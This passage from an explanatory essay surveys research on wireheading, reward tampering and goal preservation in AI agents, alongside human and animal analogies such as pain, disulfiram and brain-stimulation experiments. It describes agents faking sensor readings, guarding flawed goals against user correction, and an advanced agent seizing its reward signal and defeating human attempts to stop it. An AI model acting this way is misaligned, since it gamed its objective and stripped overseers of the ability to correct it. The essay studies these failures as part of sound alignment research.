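Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each row. For a hedonistic agent, no policy beats one that always installs the function returning 1. They do not settle whether such an agent would then care only about surviving to enjoy its scores or would not mind being switched off.

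An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, because changes to its future policy don't affect the value it calculates. It may therefore modify itself, and its calculation gives it no reason to avoid damaging its own circuits. Agents with a dualistic picture of the world are typically ignorant in this sense. An agent with a good model of its own hardware can also be ignorant, if its value function doesn't use that model.

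The theorem about realistic agents is more encouraging. If the agent starts out acting optimally by its original utility function, every later version of it will also act optimally by that function. The proof considers one modification at a time. Suppose the robot considers installing a successor that would respond badly to even one possible observation. That possibility makes installing the successor worth less than changing nothing, so the robot rejects it. Any successor it accepts will therefore choose its actions, including later modifications, as well as the original robot would have. The robot can still make harmless changes, such as installing a faster search routine, and the designers do not have to write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function.

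The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, so it does not cover the faulty rewrite of the planning software, where the robot misjudged the effect of the new code. It also assumes that the agent's observations do not depend on what it has done to its own program. The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent's behaviour actually leads to, so a successor could contain a disastrous response to some situation that its own choices will never bring about.

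Even where the theorem holds, the agent may behave in ways its designers don't like. A realistic agent with a mistake in its utility function will resist anyone who tries to correct the mistake. If its goals are supposed to change as it learns what people want, it has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also switch off any exploration its designers added, because exploring usually reduces utility. That would protect it from the fatal experiments that thorough explorers eventually make, but might leave it with mistaken beliefs about the world.

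### The counter and the pumps

An agent that uses *current-goal evaluation* judges a proposed change by the goals it has now. This is necessary for avoiding wireheading but not enough, as a simple choice shows.

Suppose a robot keeps a counter of its repairs and must choose between two futures. In future A, it completes 50 repairs and the counter reads 50. In future B, it completes none, sets the counter to 1,000 and changes its goal from making repairs to having a high count. If the robot judges each future by the goal it would have there, it compares 50 repairs with a count of 1,000 and picks B. If it judges both futures by its present goal, it compares 50 repairs with none and picks A.

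The designers might instead find counters easier to program than repairs, and make a high count the goal from the start. This robot also judges both futures by its present goal, and it picks B because 1,000 is more than 50. It doesn't have to rewrite its goal to do so. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the same limit to their theorem. A realistic chess program will not replace its utility function, but the theorem doesn't rule out the program altering the chessboard software to report a win.

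Tyler states that an agent must evaluate changes to its goals by its current goals, and that those goals must accurately represent the state of the world its designers want. He expects the second requirement to cause most of the trouble. His planet-cooling machine, which plunges its thermometers into liquid nitrogen, can meet the first requirement because its goal has only ever been low readings. He says that to do better, it would need a sophisticated understanding of its goal, including what temperature is and how thermometers measure it.

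### Would capable agents guard their goals?

The realistic agent formalizes an older argument. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent keep pursuing it. If an agent wants working pumps and foresees that a change would make it indifferent to pumps, it has the same reason to avoid the change as to avoid losing its tools. This holds even if the agent has no special attachment to its present self. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them.

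He allows for exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions, and such cases are easy to construct. An agent that expects blackmail might give itself an overwhelming aversion to paying and then let potential blackmailers inspect the change. If this deters them, it serves the agent's original goals. The theorem about realistic agents excludes this case because it assumes that what an agent observes doesn't depend on what it has done to its own code, and here the blackmailers' behaviour would depend on that.

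Omohundro also expects agents to protect the systems that measure their utility from corruption, whereas three of Ring and Orseau's agents corrupt their own measurements at the first good opportunity. These claims are compatible because they concern different goals. An agent that wants pumps to work needs an accurate test bench to find the faulty ones, while an agent that wants a high reading from the test bench has no use for accuracy. Omohundro's argument gives designers a reason to hope that an agent will defend whatever goal it has, but it doesn't help them give the agent a goal about pumps in the first place.

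### A utility function applied to a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, tries to provide such a goal by computing utility in two steps. The agent infers a model of its surroundings from everything it has done and observed, and then applies its utility function to the state of that model. If $q$ is the model and $z$ is one possible course of events behind the observations, the utility of a history $h$ is

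$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

For the repair robot, $z$ would include which pumps really work. Hibbard illustrates this with his dogs. He cannot see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges their well-being by that belief. If he watches a film, he sees all kinds of events, but he assigns them to a make-believe world and does not change his beliefs about the dogs.

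Hibbard tests the idea on a tiny artificial world with three switches, two of which the agent can see. The switches follow a repeating pattern, which a random disturbance breaks 1% of the time. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the state of the third switch. It can also overwrite both of its sensor readings with any values, which gives it a delusion box. The unseen switch always copies the state one of the visible switches had a step earlier, so an agent with accurate readings can guess correctly. An agent that overwrites its readings has to continue the pattern from memory, and its guesses get worse with every disturbance it fails to notice. Hibbard proves that the agent leaves its sensors alone once it has learned the correct model.

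The design requires some advance knowledge of the world. The agent builds its own model, so its designers cannot know beforehand which part of that model will represent a pump. They have to supply a description, in words, pictures or measurements, for the agent to match against the model it learns. Hibbard gives the example of a goal that John Smith should be healthy, which requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and health. If nothing in the model fits the description, the agent fails or keeps looking. Worse, the description may fit the wrong thing. A robot that matched "working pump" to the green lamp on the test bench would have the thermometer problem again, inside a model-based goal.

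Hibbard acknowledges other limits. He argues from examples and does not prove that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. His agent keeps its sensors accurate because it needs fresh information, but in a world without chance, an agent with a complete model would no longer need any, so it would have no particular reason to falsify its sensors or to protect them. He does prove that at least one of the best policies for such an agent leaves its utility function unchanged, even when the agent could change it. The later theorem about realistic agents covers all of the best policies.

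### Learning the goal from reward

Designers may recognise a working pump even if they cannot describe one. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* uses this ability in its design for an agent that treats reward as evidence. The agent infers its designers' utility function from the reward signal and tries to satisfy that function rather than maximise the signal.

The agent holds two sets of beliefs. $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of then observing reward $r$. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the designers' true utility function, and $C(u \mid s, r)$ is the revised probability after the agent has seen $r$ in $s$. The value of an action is

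$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s)$$

On its own, this still leaves the agent acting like a reward maximiser, although it reasons differently. If it takes the reward at face value, observing $r$ rules out every utility function that doesn't score the state at exactly $r$, so the average of $u(s)$ over the remaining functions is always $r$. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that thinks there is a two-thirds chance its designers want it to win and a one-third chance they want it to lose. A neutral position scores 0 either way, while a lost game scores −1 if they want wins and 1 if they want losses. The program's best plan is to lose while fixing its reward sensor at 1, because it will then be certain that its designers wanted it to lose and will give the loss a score of 1.

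Their remedy restricts which actions the agent may take. An action is *consistency-preserving* if, for every state it might lead to and every possible reward,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

The left side is the reward the agent predicts it will observe, and the right side is the reward it would expect from its beliefs about the designers. Fixing the sensor at 1 breaks the equality, because the program then predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, while its beliefs about the designers imply only a one-third probability of a reward of 1 for a lost game.

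The restriction prevents the agent from planning to change its own mind in a chosen direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Seeing milk should persuade you that there is milk, but the decision to look should not, and neither should holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. Under the restriction, the observed reward drops out of the calculation:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

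Losing the chess game is now worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the program prefers the neutral position, and nobody had to give it a list of the ways to tamper with a sensor.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four conditions of the reward sensor. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum. Under most settings, only the states with an accurate sensor passed the test for the restricted agent.

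The method assumes that the two sets of beliefs agree whenever nobody has tampered with the sensor, so designers have to build them to match, perhaps by checking them in a few situations where they know the sensor is intact. Two such situations were enough in the simulation, which had ten candidate utility functions, but nobody can list every candidate for a real workshop. The method also assumes that the agent tampers only when it has a reason to. The test itself allows some tampering. In the neutral chess position, the program may fix its sensor at 0, because both candidate functions would give 0 anyway. The theorem covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for later work.

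### Agents that use their current reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) addresses longer sequences with a different design. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function, as when the robot rewrites its goal, from tampering with the function's input, as when the robot holds a picture of a running pump up to its camera.

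Their analysis uses diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Even when such a chain exists, the agent may not have a reason to use it. The designers' task is to break the chain for anything they do not want the agent to influence.

A *current-reward-function agent* scores every simulated future with the reward function it has now, which removes the incentive to wirehead. The agent cannot affect its present function, which is already in place when it acts, and future functions are not used in the scoring. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a self-rewriting program.

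They illustrate the consequences with a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly gives 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The user corrects the mistake if the agent walks past. The agent can also step on two tiles, one that reverses the value of rocks and one that reverses the value of diamonds. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent makes both values positive and collects everything.

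Current-reward-function agents behave in two different ways, depending on how they regard their future selves. A *TI-considering* agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) takes into account that its later self may have a different reward function and pursue different goals. It avoids the user and the special tiles, so the mistake remains and it gathers rocks. This is Omohundro's goal-guarding agent, which Everitt called realistic in 2016. A *TI-ignoring* agent chooses each action as though its present reward function would govern all its later actions. It has no reason to use the tiles or avoid the user, so the user corrects the mistake and the agent gathers diamonds.

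Like the ignorant agent of the 2016 theorems, the TI-ignoring agent takes no account of what it will become. That put the ignorant agent at risk of damaging itself, but here it is useful because it lets designers repair their mistake. Everitt and colleagues accept the trade-off. Designers should prefer an agent that protects its reward function if they fear accidents to it, and a TI-ignoring agent if they expect to revise it. The researchers also suggest that standard algorithms may already differ in this way. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may be TI-considering, while Q-learning, which assumes the best action will follow, may be TI-ignoring.

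Some agents can plan for correction instead of just tolerating it. One treats whatever the user does as evidence of what the user wanted all along, and on the grid it goes to the user as soon as possible. Another predicts which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and waiting. It then maximises that function. Both agents seek more information, which is usually good but might lead a powerful agent to interrogate its user by force. The first agent also needs its designers to specify how the user's behaviour relates to the user's wishes. If they get this wrong, it may dismiss a genuine correction.

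These results depend on assumptions that Everitt and colleagues admit may fail. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them it will cooperate. For the agent that guards its function, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from how the user reacts. The function must also score states of the world, not which reward function comes later.

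Current-reward-function agents can still falsify their inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens, and an ordinary reward maximiser covers its view with them before walking into the goal area. Everitt and colleagues adapt Hibbard's solution and have the reward function score the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are. This raises the worry, which Majha and colleagues share, that an agent could edit its beliefs. Just as it uses its current reward function, the agent therefore forecasts its future beliefs with its current method of forming them, so a TI-ignoring agent gains nothing by altering that method.

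The reward function must then be able to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might store 90% confidence that a pump works as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second. Everitt and colleagues conclude that combining these designs can remove the motive for tampering with either the function or its inputs. They leave open how to write a good reward function and how to turn the designs into practical algorithms. They also do not consider whether a system trained on the designers' objective would adopt it.

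### The case that an advanced agent would still intervene

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its reward if it had to learn its goal from experience. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera reads. The agent can test this by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward rises to 1, the agent learns that its reward is the number the camera reads.

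The repair robot faces the same uncertainty about whether its reward depends on the pumps or on the voltage in the wire. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step from working, with a discount factor of 0.9, so that working for ever is worth 6. If the voltage is what counts, holding the wire is worth 10. If it isn't, the robot loses one step's reward and goes back to work, which is worth 5.4. The robot should therefore try the wire if it thinks the voltage explanation is more than about 13% likely. This is the two-button problem again. Unlike experimenting with the anvil, trying the wire loses little reward if it fails.

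The argument needs several assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about its reward at least as well as people would, and it must rationally weigh the possible gains and losses from an experiment. It must not start with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended. The experiment must require little sacrifice from the agent, and the agent needs a wide enough range of actions that it could somehow control its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne add that an agent far more capable than people would probably defeat their attempts to stop it. It could then go on devoting resources to making its reward more secure, to people's detriment, much as Ring and Orseau's survival agent would. Cohen and his colleagues acknowledge that almost all of these assumptions are open to dispute or might be avoided by designers.

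Designers could discourage the experiment by inspecting the robot every evening and scrapping it if they find marks on the casing. A robot that knows this would risk all its future reward by trying to reach the wire. This protection lasts only while the inspectors can detect the tampering and the robot cannot stop them. A robot that plans only a few steps ahead also has less to gain from the wire, though the *AIXIjs* agent planned only six steps ahead and still went to the tile once it was close. Another objection is that systems trained with reward may not end up pursuing reward at all. Theory alone is not enough to determine whether present models do.

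The assumption about bias is the most important one for the designs above. Hibbard's agent and the current-reward-function agents escape the argument because their designers write the goal down, so the agents don't have to learn it from the wire. This requires a goal that the designers are able to write down. Value reinforcement learning is more vulnerable because its agent learns its goal from reward. Everitt and Hutter noticed that some of the candidate utility functions might directly favour self-delusion. If one candidate in the robot's list assigns high utility to the voltage itself, evidence from an untampered wire cannot rule it out, since the voltage has always been high when the pumps were working and low when they weren't. The designers would have to leave that candidate out or give it very little weight at the start, and how to choose a suitable list is among the problems that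 Everitt and Hutter leave open.

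## How do animals avoid destroying themselves, and how well does it work?

Animals face both of the repair robot's problems. They learn by trial and error in bodies they can damage beyond repair, and their rewards reach the brain as electrical signals that a wire or a drug can imitate. Pain does much to keep them from maiming themselves. The main barrier to wireheading is anatomical, since a rat cannot reach the nerves that carry its reward.

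### How pain protects the body

The surgeon Paul Brand treated leprosy patients in India and later at a hospital in Carville, Louisiana. Leprosy destroys nerves, and his patients kept injuring hands and feet they could no longer feel. In *The Gift Nobody Wants*, Brand (1993) uses their injuries to work out what healthy nerves do.

Pain starts in nerve cells called *nociceptors*, whose endings respond to pressure, heat and other threats to the body, usually before serious injury. It takes more than 500 pounds per square inch to pierce human skin, but a constant pressure of one pound per square inch can kill it within hours by cutting off its blood supply. A finger under that constant pressure feels comfortable at first, irritated after perhaps an hour, and intolerably painful just before real damage begins. Inflammation makes an infected finger about ten times as sensitive to pain, so its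 owner stops using it while it heals.

The quickest responses happen before thought. A child who scrapes her knee rolls away from the pavement about half a second before she feels the sting, because her spinal cord triggers the movement. Brand once stepped half off the edge of a path, stretching a ligament in his ankle towards breaking point. A reflex slackened his thigh muscle and he fell on his face, which saved him from a sprain.

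Most corrections are too small to notice. Brand made socks containing tiny capsules of dye that burst under pressure, and a physical therapist wore them while running eight miles through the hospital's corridors. As he ran, the therapist unintentionally shifted his weight from his big toe and the inner side of his foot to the outer side. Leprosy patients on much shorter runs left virtually the same pattern of dye before and after. Walking gives them ulcers because they keep loading the same few square inches of skin.

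The unpleasantness of pain is separable from the sensation. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* collects cases in which people have one without the other. Some patients who receive morphine after a pain has started say that it is as intense as ever but that they no longer mind it, and some people who have had lobotomies say the same. People with pain asymbolia recognise pain but do not find it unpleasant, so it doesn't move them to protect their bodies, and they maim and sometimes kill themselves.

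### People born without pain

The best-known study of people who have never felt pain began with a boy in northern Pakistan who performed in the street, putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off the roof of a house. Cox, Reimann and colleagues then examined six children with similar histories, aged 4 to 14, from three families in the region (*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, 2006).

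The children could feel touch, pressure and tickling, and could tell warm from cold. When a doctor squeezed an Achilles tendon hard, they felt the squeeze but did not find it unpleasant. Cox and colleagues traced this to the gene SCN9A, which codes for a channel that lets sodium into nociceptors so that they can fire. They put the normal gene and the children's versions into cultured cells and measured the current through the channel. Cells with the normal gene showed a large current, while cells with the children's versions showed no more than cells without the channel.

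All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting themselves in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had suffered fractures or bone infections that nobody noticed until they limped or stopped using a limb.

Later reports describe similar cases. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes three Bedouin sisters with burns, fractures, amputated toes and missing tongue tips. *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy* concerns a Chinese man of 42 whose joints had swollen and deformed in his thirties after years of small injuries and painless fractures. His older brother, who had similar symptoms, had died in an accident. *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function* includes a woman who had appendicitis without pain, which is dangerous because pain is usually what sends people with it to hospital.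 *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients* describes five people with mutations in another gene who could tell hot food from cold but not whether it was hot enough to burn them.

These reports probably make the condition look worse than it is, because people with severe injuries are the most likely to see a specialist. *Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes a 37-year-old woman whose only related problems had been childhood burns, fairly minor fractures, and injuries to her eyes and tongue. Apart from the street performer's death, Cox and colleagues knew of no increase in early deaths in the families. There are too few known cases to give a reliable death rate.

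A pain system can also be too sensitive. Other mutations in SCN9A make the same channel open too easily and stay open too long. *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain* links more than 20 of these mutations to a disorder in which warmth or exercise brings on burning pain in the hands and feet. To be useful, a pain system needs a threshold that suits the tissue it protects, and evolution had a very long time to find one.

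### How far care can replace pain

People who cannot feel pain can still learn much of what others learn from it. The older children in the Pakistani families knew which events ought to hurt, and acted as if they were in pain after football tackles. At Carville, the staff taught patients to test bath water with a thermometer and to look for sharp edges before gripping a tool. They also made patients change their shoes at least every five hours, and used heat-sensitive cameras to find inflammation under the skin. Surgeons at Carville performed 27 amputations in the six years before this campaign and none over the next few years. Brand had no comparison group, but a fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

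Parents have a harder time enforcing these rules than the hospital's trained staff did. Branwen quotes Brand's account of a girl named Tanya, who as a toddler bit off the tip of her finger and painted with the blood. When she burned or bit herself, she felt a tingling that she rather enjoyed. She soon learned that she could get her way by pretending to bite herself. Her mother checked her feet every evening and often found a new wound. Tanya tore off her bandages and once ripped open a plaster cast. By the age of 11, she had lost both legs and most of her fingers.

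Adults who understand the danger may still care more about something else. Alma, one of the Carville patients, had lost her eyebrows and lashes to leprosy, and she kept stabbing her insensitive eye with a brush when she used mascara to make up for the loss. When Brand's wife, who was treating her, warned that she would damage the eye irreversibly, Alma replied that how she looked to others mattered more than her sight.

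### Brand's artificial pain

Brand thought engineers might supply the missing signal. He got a grant from the US National Institutes of Health to build what he called a practical substitute for pain. Engineers at Louisiana State University made temperature and pressure sensors smaller than a shirt button, and Brand's team designed a glove and a sock to hold them.

Setting the thresholds was much harder than the team expected. A sensor had to ignore the pressure of a fork in the hand but react to the same pressure from broken glass. It had to allow an occasional jump over a puddle, but the worst damage came from thousands of ordinary footsteps. Tracking how each patch of skin grew more vulnerable with use would have required a computer chip on every sensor, so the team settled for fixed thresholds. The sensors corroded or wore out within a week or two, and short circuits set off false alarms.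 Each sensor cost about $450, and a patient could ruin a $2,000 sock by taking a long walk.

The team wanted a warning that didn't hurt. Their first version, which worked like a hearing aid, hummed under normal pressure, buzzed at slight danger and gave a piercing sound when the danger was real. Patients who heard the piercing sound while turning a screwdriver assumed it was another false alarm and kept turning. Blinking lights did no better. One of the engineers, Professor Tims, concluded that a warning would protect these patients only if it really hurt.

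The next version gave an electric shock. Leprosy usually spares the warmer parts of the body, so the team taped the coil to the armpit, where patients could still feel it. Some volunteers dropped out, and those who stayed tended to see the shocks as punishment for breaking a rule. Brand thought this was because a shock in the armpit did not feel like a signal from the hand.

Brand watched Charles, one of his most conscientious volunteers, work on a motorcycle engine. Charles pulled hard on a rusted bolt and jerked back when he felt the shock. He thought for a moment, then reached under his arm and disconnected a wire. He forced the bolt loose and plugged the wire back in. Brand says he knew then that the project had failed, after five years and over a million dollars. The most elaborate glove had 20 sensors and cost nearly $10,000, while Brand estimated that his baby grandson's fingertip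 had a thousand pain detectors.

He concluded that any system that left patients free to choose was doomed. But people with healthy nerves also choose. They hold still for injections, and in an extreme case someone may saw off a trapped hand to survive. The difference is that they go on feeling the pain while they do it, whereas Charles felt nothing once he had unplugged the coil. Suppose that loosening the bolt is worth $b$ to him, the shocks cost him $p$, and disconnecting the wire costs him $c$. If he ignores the possible injury, he goes ahead whenever

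$$b > \min(p, c)$$

Turning up the voltage raises $p$, which helps only until $p$ exceeds $c$. After that, he will disconnect the wire instead, so a stronger shock has no effect. Tims was right that the signal had to hurt, but it also had to be hard to switch off. For natural pain, $c$ is usually very large.

This is only a surgeon's recollection, published about twenty years later, and Brand does not report how many patients bypassed the system or how often. The false alarms also gave patients good reason to distrust it. Reliable sensors might have worked better, but they would not have stopped Charles, whose sensor was probably correct.

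### A drug that punishes drinking

Researchers have much better data on disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking alcohol unpleasant. The body turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and an enzyme then breaks the acetaldehyde down. Disulfiram blocks that enzyme, so anyone who drinks while taking it is likely to have a racing heart, flushing, nausea and vomiting. The punishment is internal and hard to avoid once the drug is in the body, but the patient can skip the tablet.

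*Disulfiram Efficacy in the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence* (Skinner, Lahmek and colleagues, 2014) combined 22 randomised trials with 2,414 participants. It measured the drug's effect by Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between the treated and control groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Trials | Effect ($g$) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 0.58 | 0.35 to 0.82 |
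| Open (patients knew what they were taking) | 0.70 | 0.46 to 0.93 |
| Blinded | 0.01 | −0.29 to 0.32 |
| Open, with someone supervising each dose | 0.82 | 0.59 to 1.05 |
| Open, without supervision | 0.26 | −0.02 to 0.53 |

Disulfiram works only in open trials. That usually means a drug is ineffective, but Skinner and colleagues argue that disulfiram does work, because the threat of getting sick is what stops people from drinking. In a blinded trial, patients on the placebo also believe that a drink may make them ill, so both groups abstain for the same reason, whereas in an open trial only the treated group has this fear.

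The explanation is plausible, but the open trials might also have been biased, since everyone in them knew who was receiving which treatment. Such bias is less likely to explain all of disulfiram's advantage, because in open trials it also did better than naltrexone and acamprosate, two other medicines for alcohol dependence, and patients on those also knew they were getting a real drug. A helpful supervisor may also encourage a patient to stay sober whatever the tablet contains, but disulfiram did better in eight of the ten trials that supervised both groups. The trials were often weak. Of the 22, six met none of the six criteria on a quality checklist, and none met more than four.

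*Disulfiram Treatment of Alcoholism* (Anton, 1995) summarises the largest trial, which enrolled 605 men at nine Veterans Administration hospitals in the United States. Nobody supervised the doses. About 19% of the men on a full dose stayed continuously abstinent for the year, the same proportion as among those who received no dose or one too small to work. Skinner and colleagues point out that only a fifth of those who finished the trial had taken their treatment as instructed. In the terms of the inequality above, skipping a tablet is very easy, and supervision makes it harder without changing how sick a drink would make the patient.

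### Electrodes in the reward system

Pain and disulfiram discourage harmful actions. In wireheading, an animal wants more of a signal, and experiments with implanted electrodes show what some animals do when they control that signal.

Olds and Milner, whose experiments Niven drew on for his story, discovered the effect by accident at McGill University in 1953. In an account reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds recalls that they had planned to explore a part of the midbrain that controls sleep. He put a rat with an implanted electrode in an open enclosure and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported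 that rats would learn to press a lever for the current, and *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey* (Bursten and Delgado, 1958) reported a similar effect in monkeys.

Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus pressed a lever several thousand times an hour to stimulate their brains. In one 48-hour test, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing until they were exhausted. Rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, and tolerated stronger shocks for brain stimulation than for food. Their pain nerves worked and they could not switch them off, but the pain did not stop them. An unpleasant signal protects an animal only when the animal wants to avoid it more than it wants anything else available.

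How rats responded to brain stimulation depended heavily on where the electrode was. In an early survey of 76 points in the rat brain, stimulation attracted the animals at 36, repelled them at 11 and had no clear effect at the rest. Some rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down sharply after four to eight hours. Rats gave up food to the point of starvation in experiments that offered food and stimulation together for only a limited time each day, not whenever they had a lever, as popular accounts suggest. A rat that spent that time at the lever could not make up the missed meal later.

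The rats also differed from the planning agents in the theoretical arguments, such as AIXI, which could decide to seize their reward signal because they had predicted the result. The rats had to experience the current first, and they quickly lost interest without it. They pressed less if the current came even one second after the press. They often started a session slowly and needed a free burst of current to get going again.

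A few people have had similar electrodes. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a patient, known as B-19, who reported pleasure, alertness and warmth from the stimulation. He protested whenever the experimenters took the device away and pleaded to use it a few more times. Portenoy and colleagues reported in 1986 on a woman who could stimulate her own brain at home. She spent whole days doing it, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Her family eventually intervened. In both cases other people limited the stimulation, but two patients cannot show how most people would behave.

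Researchers disagree about whether such stimulation is pleasant. B-19 said that it was, and the old name "pleasure centre" implies it. But animals that work to turn the current on will often also work to turn it off, which would be odd if they simply enjoyed it. Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested the question in 1991 with electrodes that made rats eat. If the current made food more enjoyable, the rats should have made more of the facial movements that rats make when they taste something sweet. They ate more but did not make more of these movements. Berridge went on to argue that the brain has partly separate systems for wanting and liking, and that many electrodes act mainly on wanting. If he is right, a rat may press a lever thousands of times for stimulation it hardly enjoys. This would still be wireheading, because wireheading requires only that the stimulation control the rat's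 behaviour.

### Slow evolution and fast learning

Branwen explains why pain is painful by comparing two ways of improving. The first is slow and wasteful but relies on results that nobody can fake. A company that learned only whether it had gone bankrupt would get a single yes or no about millions of decisions, and couldn't tell which ones had mattered. The second is fast and uses detailed feedback but may aim at the wrong thing. For example, a manager can improve sales figures every week while the company heads toward bankruptcy.

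Many systems combine fast and slow learning processes. Branwen's clearest example comes from game-playing programs that DeepMind trained to capture flags. A fast process did most of the learning within each match, using points for things like picking up a flag. A program could collect many points and still lose the match, so a slower process compared 30 programs over many matches, replaced the losers with altered copies of the winners, and adjusted how much each kind of point counted for each program.

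Animals adapt slowly through evolution and quickly through learning within a lifetime. Death is a reliable sign of a bad decision, but it comes too late for the animal to learn anything. Branwen suggests that pain gives the animal some of evolution's feedback while it is still alive. The painfulness matters because it makes the animal treat damage to its body as a drawback in every plan, whether or not it wants to.

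He tests this against an idea from the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella, who imagined a creature that would feel good running across burning sand to reach water, because it was the right thing to do. Branwen points out that if the creature were wrong about the water, it would enjoy crippling itself and nothing would prompt it to reconsider. A person with a good enough reason can keep running despite the pain, but if the reward never arrives, the continuing pain eventually outweighs the mistaken plan. Branwen concedes that a planner who never made such mistakes might not need pain.

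Nobody has tested this account directly, but it explains why Brand's patients did so badly with a signal they could turn off. The fast process then controlled the only thing meant to correct it. The account also suggests that the safeguard will fail in predictable cases. Pain is only a measurement of damage, and evolution adjusts it over many generations. Chronic pain can go on for years without protecting anything, and a dangerous dose of radiation may not hurt when a person receives it.

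Evolution therefore relies at least as much on limiting what animals can control in their own bodies as on making damage unpleasant. Branwen notes that people can starve themselves to death, but they cannot kill themselves by deciding not to breathe or by stopping their hearts. No animal can rewire its own nociceptors or reward system by will alone. This was enough protection for most of evolutionary history because no animal had the tools to do it any other way.

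Drugs can bypass the protections that keep animals from destroying themselves. Rats and monkeys with unlimited access to intravenous stimulants have taken them until they lost dangerous amounts of weight and died. People discovered opium and alcohol without knowing anything about nerves, and surgeons now use anaesthetics to block pain. Brand describes how long-term heroin use can leave the brain unable to make enough natural painkillers, so that when some addicts stop, even the touch of a bedsheet is agony.

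In the 1960s he visited a hospital ward in Chicago where 37 patients had frostbite that had blackened both feet. The doctor in charge told him that they all had somewhere to go and that some were middle-class, though he had assumed they were homeless. They had been out drinking or taking drugs and had fallen asleep in the snow, sometimes on their own doorsteps. Their nerves had been healthy, but the alcohol they drank for pleasure had also dulled their sense of cold and pain.

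## Would pain-like sensors stop an artificial agent from damaging itself?

Brand could not make his patients obey an artificial pain, because they sometimes wanted other things more and could unplug it. The designers of a robot choose what it wants, so they can make pain part of its goal from the start. The proposal is to fit the robot with *aversive sensors*, which lower its reward when damage occurs or comes near. If $r_t$ is the reward for work at step $t$, and $d_t$ is the total that the damage sensors take off (never less than 0), the robot receives

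$$r'_t = r_t - d_t$$

A robot might lose 0.1 from its reward when a thermometer beside its processor shows that the casing is warm, 1 when it is hot, and 10 just before the processor fails. The robot doesn't need to know that it has a processor, or what death is, to learn that some actions lower its reward. It learns this from mild heat, while it is still able to learn.

Pain-like sensors seem to suit AIXI particularly well. AIXI cannot represent its own computation as part of the world, but it can predict that its rewards will fall. The designers would change its rewards without changing its hypotheses.

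### Xia's graded punishments

Xia's proposal in *The Problem with AIXI* begins with a human trainer. Hutter had suggested that a person could watch AIXI and press a reward button whenever it did the right thing, and Xia adds a punishment button. The trainer takes away a little reward when AIXI starts to lift the anvil. If AIXI plays near a volcano, the trainer rewards it for each step away from the rim.

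Bensinger replies that some dangers give no warning. Punishing AIXI for going anywhere near a cliff works if its job is to cure cancer, but if it has to rescue climbers, it must work at the edge, where one wrong movement can kill it. He also points out that punishing AIXI for tampering with its memory teaches it little if the tampering makes it forget the punishment. Xia answers that the punishments should start before AIXI gets close enough to do any harm.

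She relies on AIXI's ability to generalise. If eight deadly things have hurt more and more as they came near, a good predictor should expect the same from a ninth. Bensinger accepts that AIXI would predict very well, but he thinks it would be predicting button presses rather than danger. The trainers press the button when they believe something is deadly. If AIXI met a hazard so strange that they wouldn't recognise it, it might correctly predict that nobody would press the button, and so would have no reason to keep away.

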